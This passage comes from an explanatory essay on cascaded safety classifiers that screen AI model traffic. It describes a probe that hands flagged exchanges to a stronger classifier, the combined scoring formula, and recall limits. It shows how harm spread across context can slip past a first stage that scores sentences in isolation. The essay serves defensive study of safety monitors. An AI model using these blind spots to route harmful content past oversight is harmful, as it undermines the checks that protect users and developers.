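Reading everything in context took 50% more computation than the old system, so Cunningham and colleagues tried cascades. In the first, a language model about a third the size of the main classifier checked every exchange and sent about 10% on for further review. The rate of serious failures stayed the same, and computation fell by more than 80%, partly because of newer models and other efficiency improvements.

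In the final version, a probe does the first check. The researchers ran this version for a month on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, without letting it block anything. The probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second classifier, and the system would have refused 0.05% of all exchanges, or about one in 110 of those the probe flagged. A probe that refused exchanges directly at that threshold would have been unusable. The system had one serious failure in testing, but this doesn't prove that it is safer than the previous two, because at their failure rate one would expect only 1.7 failures in the same number of queries.

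This kind of second look suits the fraud leaflet. A screen reacts to the fake message, and a classifier with a wider view recognises the warning. But the wider view can also dilute a harmful passage that the screen correctly found. The final cascade reduces this danger by keeping the probe's opinion. For exchanges that reach the second stage, the final score is

z = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

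If the system refuses when *z* is above 0 and the probe gives a logit of +2, the second classifier has to score below −2.4 to clear the exchange. A developer could also point the second classifier to the passage that caused the alarm, so that it has both the context and the location.

A first-stage screen has to be fairly selective to save much computation. The windowed guards in the Wikipedia test flagged 29.4% of harmless texts, so as a first stage they would send the second classifier about five times as much harmless traffic as the probe did.

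Kramár and colleagues built a different cascade for prompts to Gemini. The probe clears a prompt if its score is below a lower threshold and flags it if the score is above an upper one. Only the prompts in between, about 8% of the total, go to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This combination had a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone, but the error bars were wide. Passing more prompts to Flash eventually made the error rise again. Unlike Anthropic's cascade, this one doesn't recheck prompts with very high probe scores, so the probe could flag a harmless security lesson that strongly resembles an attack without Flash ever checking it.

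A weaker first stage can improve the results of a stronger classifier if the two make different mistakes. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (2025) found that some cascades slightly outperformed the strong classifier alone, even without combining the scores. They think the first stage removed many harmless prompts that the second would have flagged, but few harmful ones.

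The second stage of a cascade checks only the texts that the first stage passes on. The cascade's recall is therefore the fraction of harmful texts that the first stage passes on, multiplied by the fraction of those that the second stage catches. If the first stage passes on 90% of harmful texts, the cascade can't catch more than 90%, however good the second classifier is.

For harm that exists only in combination, the limit can be far lower. Suppose the first stage scores sentences in isolation and passes 5.5% of all texts to the second. It can't distinguish the harmful survey summary from any other summary, so it passes on only about 5.5% of these harmful summaries. Even with a perfect second classifier, the system would miss more than 94% of them.

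The first stage therefore needs some access to context, even if it must use little compute. Anthropic's probe scores one token at a time but still has this access, because the activations at each token can carry information from everything before it. When the probe reaches "Reply 14 accuses the manager", the activations may already reflect who wrote reply 14. The probe's training determines whether it can use that information, and the weapons tests don't measure whether it can. A developer could check by sending the second classifier a random sample of the exchanges that the probe cleared. But if one exchange in 10,000 is harmful, even a sample of 100,000 would contain at most about ten harmful ones.
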